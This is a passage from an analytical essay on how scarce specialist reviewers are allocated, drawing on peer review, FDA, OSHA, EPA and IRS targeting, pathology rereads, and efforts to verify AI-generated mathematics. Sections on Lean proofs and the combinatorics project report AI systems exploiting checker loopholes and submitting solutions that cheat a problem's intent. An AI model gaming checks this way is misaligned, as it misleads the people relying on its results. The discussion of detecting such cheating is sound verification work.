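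Rozencweig and colleagues report that for 85 of 911 ICLR 2018 papers (9%), no reviewer had a text similarity above 0.1. That threshold is above the average of about 0.03 across all pairings, but the software still found no strong match for these papers. The scores don't show whether the conference had no specialist or had one whose publications looked different.

Someone who knows the field can often tell whether a paper's reviewers are qualified to judge it. At NIPS 2016, area chairs picked one senior reviewer for each paper by hand and checked that at least three of its reviewers were highly competent. NeurIPS also told reviewers for one of its 2026 tracks to check that their assigned papers fell within their expertise and to say so if they didn't feel qualified.

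### One specialist on a grant panel

Many funders use standing panels, in which a fixed group of scientists judges many proposals. If twenty members each know three topics well, they can cover sixty topics once or thirty topics twice. A panel that covers a broad field will therefore have many topics that only one member understands. If that member has a conflict of interest, nobody else on the panel understands the topic well enough to judge the proposal.

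The outcome for such a proposal depends on how the panel combines its members' opinions. Suppose a specialist's score is typically off by 1 point on a ten-point scale and a generalist's by 3, and their errors are independent. Averaging the specialist's score with those of two generalists gives a typical error of about 1.45 points, which is worse than the specialist's score alone. Zahorodnii and colleagues show that the best weight for each person's score is proportional to one divided by the square of that person's typical error. The specialist then gets nine times the weight of each generalist, and the typical error falls to 0.9.

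If all twenty members' votes count equally, the typical error is only about 0.66 when the nineteen generalists make independent mistakes. It rises to about 2.85 when they all make the same mistake, and the specialist's vote then barely changes the result. Shared mistakes are likely when members don't understand a proposal and all rely on the same short presentation of it.

Finding the right weights is difficult in practice. Zahorodnii and colleagues tested one method on a 2023 neuroscience conference, giving more weight to reviewers whose scores had been close to the average on other papers. This cut the squared error of the estimates, measured against the average score of all reviewers, by 16%. But a specialist who notices flaws others miss will often disagree with the average, so this method could give the most useful reviewer the least weight. It also did worse than simple averaging in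 a simulation with three reviews per paper.

Discussion gives the specialist a chance to persuade the others, but the decision may then depend on one person's biases. In the randomised grant competition, evaluators closest to a proposal's subject gave lower scores. Danielle Li found that committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) instead favoured applicants whose earlier work their members had cited, but also judged those applicants' proposals more accurately. Removing everyone with a link to an applicant could therefore reduce favouritism but leave the panel less able to judge the proposal.

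Boudreau (2026) observes in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that causal research on peer review has been limited, so it is hard to predict whether a lone specialist will help or hurt a given proposal. A panel can rely less on that one specialist by asking a second specialist from outside for a written review.

### Asking applicants to review one another

In distributed review, the people who submit work also judge it. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* cites earlier uses of it for allocating telescope time and US National Science Foundation grants. This helps coverage because each submission brings in someone who should know its subject. But applicants can't review their own work. If five independent applicants work on the same topic, each proposal has four potential specialist reviewers, but a proposal that is the only one on its topic has none.

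NIPS 2016 asked authors to volunteer as reviewers and typically gave each paper three volunteer reviewers and three invited ones. About 70% of the volunteers were PhD students, compared with 12% of the invited reviewers. The two groups' scores had similar biases and variance, although junior reviewers were less confident. The organisers also asked invited reviewers to recruit someone with a similar background, which added about 500 people. This expands a pool quickly, but most of the people it adds are in fields that already have reviewers.

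The 2023 neuroscience conference used only authors as reviewers. Its 527 abstracts received an average of 9.1 reviews each from 589 reviewers. Two reviewers of the same abstract agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.16. At ICLR that year, where separately selected reviewers read full papers, the correlation was 0.36. Averaging more reviews makes up for much of this difference. By a standard formula, the average of nine author reviews would correlate at about 0.64 with the average from another group of the same size, compared with 0.68 for ICLR's average of 3.8 reviews. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, since all nine reviewers could miss the same error.

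Agreement at ICLR was higher among confident reviewers, with a correlation of 0.49 between the 10% who gave their own confidence the top rating. At the neuroscience conference, people whose own abstracts scored well were no better at predicting the average scores of other abstracts, so success as an author wasn't a useful substitute for expertise.

Distributed review may also work less well for AI outputs. Someone who submits an AI-written proof may not understand it, and so may be unable to judge anyone else's.

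### Rising submissions and limits on applications

Submissions to NeurIPS grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). AI CERTs puts the number of reviewers in 2025 at 20,518. Since 2016, submissions have grown about ninefold and reviewers about sixfold. In 2016, the average reviewer wrote 4.2 reviews, enough for 5.6 per paper. At that workload, the 2025 reviewers could have provided only about four per paper.

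NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* announced that the 2026 conference would try to give each area chair papers from a single subject. This should help chairs notice when a paper in their subject lacks a specialist reviewer. A paper that spans two subjects could still go to a chair who knows only one of them.

Some funders limit applications instead. In July 2025, NIH announced that it would accept at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. The limit began with the 25 September 2025 deadline (University of Maryland, Baltimore, *NOT-OD-25-132*, 2025). NIH also said it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions* lists the policy as still in effect, with exceptions for some training and conference grants.

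NIH said it had seen investigators submit large numbers of applications, according to University of Illinois Chicago's *NIH to Limit AI Use, Cap P.I. Grant Applications*. *NIH Just Capped Grant Applications at Six Per Year* (Almeida, 2026) reports, citing the agency's notice, that one investigator had submitted more than 40 in a single round. If each application needs three reviewers, reducing 40 applications to six would save 102 reviews.

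The limit will mostly save time for reviewers who know the fields of the most prolific applicants. It will therefore do little for a topic that only one panel member understands, unless prolific applicants also work on that topic. The limit also applies to scientists who lead a project jointly, so co-leading a colleague's interdisciplinary proposal may use up one of a scientist's six applications.

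## What inspection and audit records show about targeting

Inspection and audit agencies provide better evidence about errors than conferences do, because they record what they find in each inspection or audit. They also have too few qualified staff, and can check only a fraction of the factories, workplaces or tax returns they oversee.

### How the FDA chooses factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make medicines for the American market, and more than half of these factories are abroad. Until 2012, the law required the FDA to inspect domestic factories every two years but set no such schedule for foreign ones. It now requires a risk-based schedule for both, so the FDA gives every factory a risk score. According to the FDA's *Understanding CDER’s Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2018), the score depends on factors including the type of drug, the number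 of patients exposed, past violations and recalls, the record of other factories in the same country, and the time since the last inspection. Some of these factors are based on data and others on experts' judgement.

A factory that has never had a routine inspection goes on the list whatever its score. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has followed these inspections since 1998. GAO's *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022) explains that the FDA also sets a coverage floor by requiring an inspection if a factory hasn't had one for five years. Officials consider such factories a significant risk, but they don't know how large it is. When it planned its 2020 inspections, the FDA had about 4,200 factories in its catalogue and enough staff for 1,500 routine visits. It set aside 450 of those visits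 (30%) for mandatory inspections and gave the other 1,050 to the factories with the highest scores.

A coverage floor applies only to the places an agency knows about. Some foreign factories supply the American market through another country without realising that they have to register with the FDA, and officials believe there are many. In 2023, contaminated eyedrops from an Indian factory that had never registered infected more than 80 Americans and killed four, as Fortune (2024) reports. An organisation that wants a coverage floor for AI outputs likewise needs a complete list of those outputs first.

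The catalogue also listed factories that didn't need inspecting. In 2017 and 2018, they accounted for about 40% of the inspections assigned to the FDA's China office. Local staff then began phoning newly registered factories to check whether they needed an inspection, and by 2019 the share was below 10%. Generalists could similarly screen AI outputs, for example by removing duplicates and withdrawn work before a specialist sees the queue.

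### When the floor outgrows the budget

The FDA stopped most inspections when the pandemic began. From March to October 2020 it did three foreign drug inspections, down from more than 600 in the same months of each of the previous two years. The FDA had largely resumed inspections by 2022 but had too few inspectors to catch up. GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) counts 1,065 drug inspections in 2023, 36% fewer than in 2019. Vacancies for drug inspectors rose from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024. Over roughly the same period, the FDA hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 posts and lost 105. Many of those who left were experienced, and GAO estimates that a new inspector may need two to three years of training.

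By September 2024, about 2,000 drug factories had not had a routine FDA inspection since before the pandemic, according to the Associated Press' *Nearly 2,000 drug manufacturing plants are overdue for FDA inspections* (2024). They made up 42% of the registered factories that the FDA had inspected before May 2019. At the 2023 pace, inspecting only the overdue factories would have taken almost two years and left no inspections for new drugs, complaints or the factories with the highest risk scores.

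The backlog crowded out visits to high-risk factories. The FDA responded by planning shorter inspections for some low-risk ones, and in 2024 the share of visits planned for higher-risk factories rose for the first time since the pandemic began. A floor that guarantees every site a full visit can use up all inspection capacity when staff leave. It is safer to set the floor as a share of available reviews, or to let a shorter review satisfy it.

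The shortage has continued. GAO's *FDA’s Oversight Responsibilities* (February 2026) notes that the FDA had still not carried out the recommendation to address why inspectors leave, including heavy travel and workload. Meanwhile, the government had proposed cutting about 3,500 FDA jobs. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, November 2026) described an agency still recovering from the previous year's staff losses, with more than 1,000 vacancies across all its work.

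The pandemic years also show that a record of targeted visits can be misleading. FDA inspectors found violations serious enough for official action in 13% of inspections in 2019 and 30% in 2021, although the number of inspections with such violations fell from roughly 220 to 110. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that factories had become worse, because the FDA had cut routine visits and kept more of those prompted by a specific problem, where inspectors are more likely to find violations.

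### Finding out which inspections prevent injuries

A high rate of findings doesn't prove that inspections prevent harm, either. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sends inspectors to dangerous workplaces, so comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones can make inspections look harmful, as it can with double-read scans. Comparing injuries before and after a visit can make inspections look more useful than they are. If inspectors visit a workplace after an unusually bad year, injuries will probably fall even if the visit achieves nothing.

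One OSHA programme avoided both problems by choosing some of its inspections at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this random selection to compare similar workplaces with and without an inspection. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. That implies an average of about 27 serious injuries over the same period at workplaces that were not inspected.

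They then used machine learning to estimate how the effect of an inspection differed between workplaces, and how many injuries OSHA would have prevented by choosing workplaces in other ways. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

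The simpler rule is much easier to apply because predicting injuries requires only records of past injuries and of the workplaces, while predicting how many injuries a visit would prevent requires an experiment or something close to one. The two rules give similar lists if an inspection prevents about the same percentage of injuries at every workplace. At 9%, a visit prevents nine injuries at a workplace that would have had 100, but only 0.9 at one that would have had ten. An organisation reviewing AI outputs can therefore start by ranking them by risk if specialists catch and fix a similar share of errors in each field. It should use the full review value where that share varies a lot, as it does between specialists and generalists in field C.

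Even the simpler rule depends on firms recording injuries honestly. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* describes research at the University of Pennsylvania suggesting that choosing by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that follow the rules. This method also misses firms that underreport injuries and firms whose dangerous conditions haven't yet hurt anyone. The OSHA lottery provides little evidence about these firms, because the programme targeted workplaces that already looked dangerous.

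### Keeping every polluter at some risk of a visit

The US Clean Water Act covers more than 300,000 facilities, and inspectors reach fewer than 10% of them a year, according to Stanford University (2018). In *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018) trained a model to predict which facilities would fail an inspection. Inspecting the facilities with the highest predicted risk could detect more than seven times as many violations as current practice.

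This plan would leave most facilities with no chance of a visit, and their owners might work that out. Hino and colleagues therefore also tried plans that guaranteed every facility a minimum chance of inspection and kept each state within its own inspection budget. The gain fell from seven times as many violations to about twice as many for the same number of inspections, which is still a large improvement. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, uses the lower figure when describing the method. Because the plans combined several restrictions, the drop can't be attributed to the minimum chance alone.

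Guaranteeing every facility a minimum chance of inspection can still take up a large share of visits when there are so many facilities. Suppose inspectors can make 30,000 visits to 300,000 facilities. A 1% chance for each facility would take 3,000 visits, or a tenth of the total, and a 5% chance would take half.

The sevenfold gain is also a prediction, made by a model trained on facilities that inspectors had chosen to visit. If those facilities were unusual, the model could be wrong about the rest. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* describes a direct test of this concern with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A model of hazardous-waste violations had data on only about 2% of sites. It predicted that using its scores to choose inspections would raise the share that found severe violations by 46%. In a national field test comparing its selections with the EPA's own,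 the increase was 79%.

This is good evidence that a model can target well despite learning from a small, unrepresentative set of sites. But the test compared two lists of suspected violators, so it couldn't show how many violations there were at sites that neither the model nor the EPA would have picked.

### Collecting tax while measuring evasion

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs two kinds of audit because it has two aims. Its operational audits mostly target tax returns that seem likely to understate the tax owed, and they focus on particular issues. Its National Research Program picks about 15,000 returns a year at random within groups of taxpayers and examines each almost line by line.

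*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the IRS uses its random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to report, discover new kinds of misreporting, and estimate wrongly paid tax credits. The IRS also uses them to train the risk score that helps choose operational audits. It doesn't train the score on the results of operational audits, so the score can't simply reinforce its own past choices.

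These audits are expensive and burden honest people. Each year from 2006 to 2014, 47% to 56% of the audits led to no meaningful change in the tax owed. Henderson and colleagues, working with the IRS, asked whether a single set of audits could both collect money and measure misreporting.

Their method, adaptive bin sampling, works in four steps:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
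2. A formula turns the predictions into scores. One setting controls how strongly the scores favour high predictions, from hardly at all to almost completely.
3. The program groups returns with similar scores into bins.
4. For each audit, it draws a bin at random, with better odds for bins with higher average scores, then draws a return at random from that bin.

The program can also audit a few of the highest predictions for certain. For every other return,

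expected chance of audit = number of random draws × chance of drawing its bin / number of returns in the bin.

Suppose there are 100 draws. A low-risk bin has 500 returns and a 10% chance of selection on each draw, so each of its returns has a 2% chance of an audit. A high-risk bin has 200 returns and a 60% chance of selection, so each of its returns has a 30% chance of an audit. If an audit in the low-risk bin finds $1,000, it adds $50,000 to the estimated total, while the same finding in the high-risk bin adds about $3,300. Any random audit weights its findings by probability in the same way. A minimum chance of selection for each bin keeps the weights from becoming too extreme.

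Henderson and colleagues tested the method on past random audits with known results. Each selection rule could pick 600 of more than 10,000 returns a year and received the results a year late. All the rules began with two years of random audits. In the table, bias is the average error in the estimate of average misreporting, and spread is the standard deviation of that error, both as a percentage of the true figure.

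| How returns were chosen | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random part only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, set for more revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, set for steadier estimates | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
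| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Auditing only the cases with the highest predictions found the most tax but gave the most biased estimate. Making 10% of the audits random cut the bias by more than half and found 5% less tax, a difference that could be due to chance. Adaptive bins almost eliminated the bias, with a similar loss of revenue.

In any one year, though, the 10% rule with the model's estimate would often be closer to the truth than adaptive bins, because its estimates varied much less. But Henderson and colleagues consider an estimate without a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public uses, and unbiasedness is a policy priority at the IRS. Averaging several years of estimates also tends to cancel out random errors but doesn't remove bias. An organisation that only wants an early warning about a field might still reasonably accept some bias to get a steadier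 estimate.

The test probably understates the danger of pure targeting. Every rule started with random audits and chose from a pool that was a random sample. The predictions were also so noisy that selecting only the returns with the highest predictions still led to audits of many ordinary returns by accident. Henderson and colleagues warn that this accidental variety might not be enough in a larger population.

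Adding results from non-random audits also improved the model's predictions. The IRS trains its score only on random audits, which is safe but wastes useful data. Using both kinds would be better, as long as the random audits continue and the estimates account for how each return was chosen.

### Rereading pathology slides

Hospitals also have to choose which diagnoses a second pathologist rereads. Stephen Raab and colleagues compared a random review of 5% of cases with a focused review of types of case thought to be prone to error. The random review found 27 major errors in about 7,400 cases (0.36%), and the focused review found 12 in 380 (3.2%). A focused reread was about nine times as likely to find a major error.

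The random review still found more major errors in total, because it covered about twenty times as many cases. In 11 of its cases the error harmed the patient, moderately in two. A department that did only focused reviews would have missed any of these errors outside its chosen types.

Error rates in the focused review ranged from zero in two subspecialties to 6% in another. The review covered only 380 cases across several subspecialties, so the zero rates may have been due to chance.

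The wider evidence on pathology also suggests that targeting helps, but it doesn't establish how much to target. Paxton reports that a guideline panel considered more than 800 studies and took data from 137 articles. The Pathologist describes "some evidence" that targeted reviews find more disagreements than random ones. Under the guideline, each department decides which cases to reread, based on the material it sees.

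### How past findings can keep a problem hidden

In these studies, good targeting found more problems per review than random selection or current practice. Similarly, in the Gujarat experiment, visits to plants that officials chose were more useful than extra visits made at random. Targeting becomes risky when an agency uses one year's findings to decide where to look the next year.

Suppose 20% of factories break the rules in both the north and the south of a country. Inspectors visit ten in each region and happen to find three violations in the north and one in the south. The agency concludes that the north's violation rate is three times as high and sends every inspector there the following year. More visits bring the north's measured rate down towards 20%, but the south's stays at 10% because nobody goes back. The agency will keep believing that the north's rate is twice as high, and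 its inspectors will keep finding violations there, which makes the policy look successful.

More data from the north can't correct this mistake. An agency has to visit the south or get evidence about it some other way. Many agencies do get such evidence, because workplaces report injuries whether or not an inspector comes, and patients complain to the FDA about bad medicines. But a user of a flawed AI proof or legal opinion may never notice the flaw, so fields with few specialists have less protection against this feedback loop than factories do.

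Agencies break the loop in different ways. Under the FDA's five-year rule, a long gap since the last inspection is a reason to inspect, so a factory can't stay unexamined just because its score is low. This guarantees coverage, but the inspections are somewhat predictable and aren't a random sample. The IRS audits some taxpayers at random, which provides such a sample and also gives every kind of taxpayer some reason to worry. Henderson and colleagues didn't model this deterrent effect, and they describe the evidence that audits deter evasion as mixed.

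The hazardous-waste test is the best evidence that the loop is not inevitable, because a model trained on past choices still improved on the EPA's own choices. A biased record can be good enough for finding violators, but it is a much weaker basis for deciding that a place is safe.

### How large a random share to reserve

The main objection to random audits is that they take qualified people away from places with known problems. Even when half of the audits change nothing, someone has to do the work and somebody else has to put up with it. The loss is limited, however, and easy to calculate. If a targeted review finds k times as many errors as a random one, reserving a share s of the budget for random reviews reduces the number of errors found by about

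s × (1 − 1/k).

Targeted tax audits found about 3.4 times as much money as random ones, so making 10% of audits random should reduce revenue by about 7%. The actual loss was 5%. A somewhat smaller loss than estimated is to be expected, because an agency gives up its least promising targeted audits first. In pathology, where targeted reviews find about nine times as many major errors as random ones, making 10% of reviews random would reduce the number of major errors found by about 9%. The percentage lost can't exceed the percentage made random, however good the targeting is, as long as the agency gives up average or below-average targets.

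Only the tax study directly tested the size of the random share, and it supports about 10% for a large field. Raab and colleagues reread a random 5% of all cases, but that was a share of the cases, not of the review budget. The water-pollution study supports keeping some chance of a visit everywhere but doesn't show what the minimum should be. Johnson and colleagues show how valuable a lottery can be but don't recommend a size.

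The number of random reviews matters as well as their share of all reviews. In the tax study, 10% meant 60 random audits a year, and an estimate based on those alone was typically off by more than a third. The random audits were useful mainly for correcting a model that was also trained on the other 540 audits.

Field C's specialists do 208 reviews a year, so choosing 10% of them at random would give about 21 random reviews. If the true error rate were 20%, an estimate from those reviews would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 17 percentage points. Choosing half of the reviews at random would reduce that to about eight points. If the field's ranking doubles the chance of finding an error, the specialists would find about 5% fewer errors with 10% of reviews random than with every review chosen by the ranking, and 25% fewer with half random.

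In a field that specialists have never examined, nobody knows whether the ranking works better than chance. If it doesn't, k is 1 and random reviews find as many problems as targeted ones. Reviewers can therefore start with mostly random reviews and reduce the random share towards 10% as results show that the ranking works, provided they keep enough random reviews to notice when it stops working.

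## Case reports from mathematics and software security

Mathematicians who check AI proofs usually choose which ones to read, so the share they find correct can be a poor guide to the proofs they don't read. The clearest example comes from Banach space theory, which deals largely with infinite-dimensional spaces.

### 709 packets waiting and 41 reviewed

*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) describes an automated search for answers to open questions in mathematics. Scripts scanned research papers for phrases such as "we ask" and "we do not know" and queued 1,433 papers. AI agents then read the passages, picked questions that seemed approachable, and wrote up substantive results as "packets" for people to inspect. By July 2026, people had reviewed 41 packets, verifying 31 and rejecting 10, while another 709 were awaiting review.

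| What the packet contains | Packets waiting |
|---|---:|
| Claimed full solution | 126 |
| Claimed counterexample | 102 |
| Partial result | 211 |
| Result that depends on an unproved step | 14 |
| Answer that already exists in the literature | 256 |

The 31 verified packets are 76% of the 41 reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the other 709, because Acuaviva and Acuaviva reviewed the packets that seemed worth checking. Suppose 100 of the 750 packets looked convincing and 80% of those were correct, while only 30% of the other 650 were. Reviewing 41 convincing packets would turn up about 33 correct ones, although only 37% of all the packets would be correct. If the 41 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would be about 61% to 86%. Without random selection, the 41 verdicts alone are compatible with any overall rate from 4% to 99%.

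The reviewed packets may also have differed in type from those still waiting. More than a third of the waiting packets report an answer that already exists, and checking such a report differs from checking a new proof. Acuaviva and Acuaviva don't break down the verdicts by type. Reviewing a random 41 of the 228 packets that claim to settle a question would have taken the same number of reviews, though probably more hours, and would have given a usable error rate for the most important group.

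Reviewing a proof can also require more than a yes-or-no verdict. The same project tried five harder problems that people had chosen, and the AI's proofs were essentially correct for four. The fifth proof had the right overall plan and most of the details, but some parts were only sketched, and people had to reorganise the argument and make those parts precise. A specialist who gets such an output has to decide whether to reject it or spend much longer finishing it.

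Acuaviva and Acuaviva say verification is one of their main bottlenecks, and they chose this field because they could judge the results. They have since scanned a larger collection and found signs of open questions in 15,666 papers, about eleven times the number in the main queue. At the same yield, those papers would produce about 8,000 packets. The yield could be lower, since the main queue favoured promising papers, or higher, since newer models are better than the one they used.

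### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was far broader. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts about 372 of them. According to Leech and colleagues, it claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 (about 6% of all the problems it tried) and special cases of another 27%.

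OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two needed. The review that found the error therefore dealt with all three at once.

Other manuscripts in the release also depend on one another. For example, a 62-page proof settles Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof relies on two other new results in the release, which nobody had confirmed when they wrote. A specialist who read only the 62 pages couldn't vouch for the conclusion. If each of the three proofs had an independent 5% chance of a fatal error, there would be a 14% chance that at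 least one failed. Specialists should therefore give priority to results that many others rely on.

By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The 17 withdrawn or repaired manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722 released, but the error rate can't be determined without knowing how many were carefully read. The record would be impressive if people had read them all, but if they had read only 50, about a third of those would have needed correction or withdrawal.

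There seems to be no public record of who has checked which manuscripts, or of how many a specialist has read. OpenAI's public history records corrections and withdrawals, so readers cannot tell a manuscript that a specialist read and found sound from one that nobody opened. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned of possible errors in results without a formal proof. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

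There is also no count that shows whether people read the famous problems first, only hints that they did. News coverage concentrated on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) opens with a mathematician who thinks a human would have won an instant Fields Medal for that proof. Leech and colleagues also begin with it, and they link to an independent check of its Lean code. But press coverage isn't review, and a famous result may still get few careful readers.

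Some mathematicians started with the topics they knew best. Melissa Lee of Monash University, quoted by the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026), describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Brendan Hassett of Brown University had a similar experience with the write-up he knew best, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarising a report by The Verge.

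If these reactions are typical, volunteers match themselves to papers fairly well, because each picks a subject they understand. That doesn't help a paper whose few specialists are busy or stop reading after a page.

### What a Lean proof leaves for the specialist

About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Leech and colleagues give 42% because they count only complete Lean proofs. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

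A complete Lean proof can save a specialist a great deal of work. The quasi-Riemann paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of its theorem takes up nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, whose zeros the theorem is about. Someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true can concentrate on those lines instead of the whole paper.

Xena recommends further tests when AI wrote the code, because Lean has had at least one bug that affected the soundness of its checks and AI systems sometimes exploit loopholes to reach a goal. As of mid-November, nobody had run these tests systematically on OpenAI's release. Much of this work requires someone who knows Lean well rather than a specialist in the field, so an organisation can give it to a generalist.

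The specialist still has to judge whether the formal statement means what the paper claims. *From Solvers to Research* explains that a proof checker establishes only that a formal statement follows from the stated axioms and definitions. A statement can be true merely because it applies to nothing. Any claim about "every whole number that is both even and odd" is true, since there are no such numbers. A long list of technical conditions can also rule out every case, and it may take someone who knows the subject to notice.

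Sometimes the Lean code doesn't contain the paper's main theorem. Xena's post, in a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), counts about 38 such cases among 290 theorems with code, or 13%. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said the code proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

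These mismatches affect where specialist time is most useful. Suppose that reading an informal proof takes forty hours and comparing a formal statement with a paper takes two. In one working week, a specialist could read one proof or compare twenty statements. If 13% of the statements omitted the main theorem, the specialist would find two or three papers that had seemed proved but weren't. Reading one proof instead could expose at most one bad paper, unless others depended on it. Checking the statements first would also show which papers still needed a full reading.

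A formal proof can't show that a result is new, either. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* reports that all ten came with Lean proofs with no unproved steps. Experts then read the nearly 250 pages of manuscripts. According to Scientific American, they found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. A proof checker could not have found the missing citations, because they don't affect whether a proof is valid.

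People also have to judge whether a result matters and work out why it is true. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean but considers this basically an appeal to authority. He says he doesn't know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

This is a demanding standard, and an organisation that only wants to avoid errors can reasonably accept a proof that Lean has verified once someone has checked the statement. Review can also aim at understanding, which can justify reading a proof that is almost certainly correct. For that purpose, a result that other mathematicians could build on would deserve a specialist's time more than an equally difficult but isolated one.

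### Other projects that rely on expert verdicts

Bolzano, an open-source AI system, attempted about 3,800 open problems from papers in combinatorics and theoretical computer science. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) report that the system flagged 485 outputs as promising and solved about 214 problems. Most of the 214 is an estimate based partly on AI assessments, although they say feedback from the source papers' authors suggests the estimate is reasonable.

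For papers from STOC 2026, a leading computer science conference, Zámečník and colleagues counted only results that they had checked carefully and that the papers' authors had confirmed. Four of 41 promising outputs (10%) met this standard, though for two of the four, the authors had reviewed only the main idea and not the full proof. In the other three collections, an estimated 210 of 444 promising outputs (47%) were solutions. The STOC problems may have been harder, and Bolzano used an older model on them than on two of the other collections. But the stricter standard must also explain some of the gap, because Zámečník and colleagues sent only four selected STOC results to the papers' authors. Four is therefore a minimum for the number of correct STOC results, and the 10% figure is not an estimate of how often Bolzano was right.

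The person who posed a question is a sensible choice to review the answer, since they know what a satisfactory one would look like. Relying on them gets harder as the number of answers grows, because someone whose papers contain twenty open questions could receive twenty long proofs in a week.

Zámečník and colleagues didn't systematically review the roughly 3,315 outputs that Bolzano hadn't flagged. If 1% of those contained a valid solution, the screening missed about 33. One-sided verification is meant to limit this kind of loss.

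In the remaining case, described in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI 29 open problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. OpenAI's internal models returned 21 proposed solutions. Cainelli and colleagues consider ten of these genuine, including three counterexamples. At least four relied on some form of cheating, and the other seven still needed assessment. These judgments are informal and don't certify that the solutions are correct or new.

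This case shows why a formal proof may not be enough. Some of the problems require a rule that pairs up the objects in two collections and explains why the collections are the same size. A program can cheat by listing both collections and pairing their items in order. This always works if the collections are known to be the same size, but it doesn't explain why they are. Lean could certify that the pairing is valid in every case. A mathematician can see from the definition that it lacks the required explanation, but the experts whom Cainelli and colleagues asked had no formal test for telling such pairings from explanatory ones.

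AI may be able to do some of this screening. Cainelli and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 102 artificial submissions, half legitimate and half designed to hide a cheat. It classified all of them correctly, taking less than 14 seconds each. The problems were simpler than the real ones, and Astra had written the submissions itself, so the result may not carry over to the proposals still awaiting a verdict.

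The seven proposals without a verdict include some of the most important, such as a proposed answer to a question about symmetry that mathematicians have studied for decades. Of the 14 with a verdict, 71% succeeded. But easy cases tend to get verdicts first, so the success rate could change substantially once someone has reviewed the rest. It would be 48% if all seven failed and 81% if all seven succeeded.

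| Project | What the AI worked on | Candidate results | Verdicts so far |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Acuaviva and Acuaviva | Questions from a queue of 1,433 papers | 750 | 31 verified, 10 rejected |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 problems | 372 | Three manuscripts withdrawn, no count of those confirmed |
| Bolzano | About 3,800 problems | 485 | Four confirmed by source authors, about 210 more estimated |
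| Cainelli and colleagues | 29 problems | 21 | Ten judged genuine, four cheating, seven undecided |

These figures can't be compared as success rates, because "verified", "confirmed" and "genuine" mean different things. They show how the supply of specialists limits what anyone can learn. The combinatorics project was the only one with a small enough number of candidates for a few qualified people to look at them all, and even they couldn't reach a verdict on a third of the candidates.

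Google DeepMind's study of 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős also relied on people to judge correctness and novelty. *From Solvers to Research* notes that the record of AI-assisted work on Erdős problems distinguishes results involving existing literature from other kinds of progress. Specialists need to make this distinction, or a system that is good at finding existing answers will seem good at discovering new ones.

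### Who should pay for the checking

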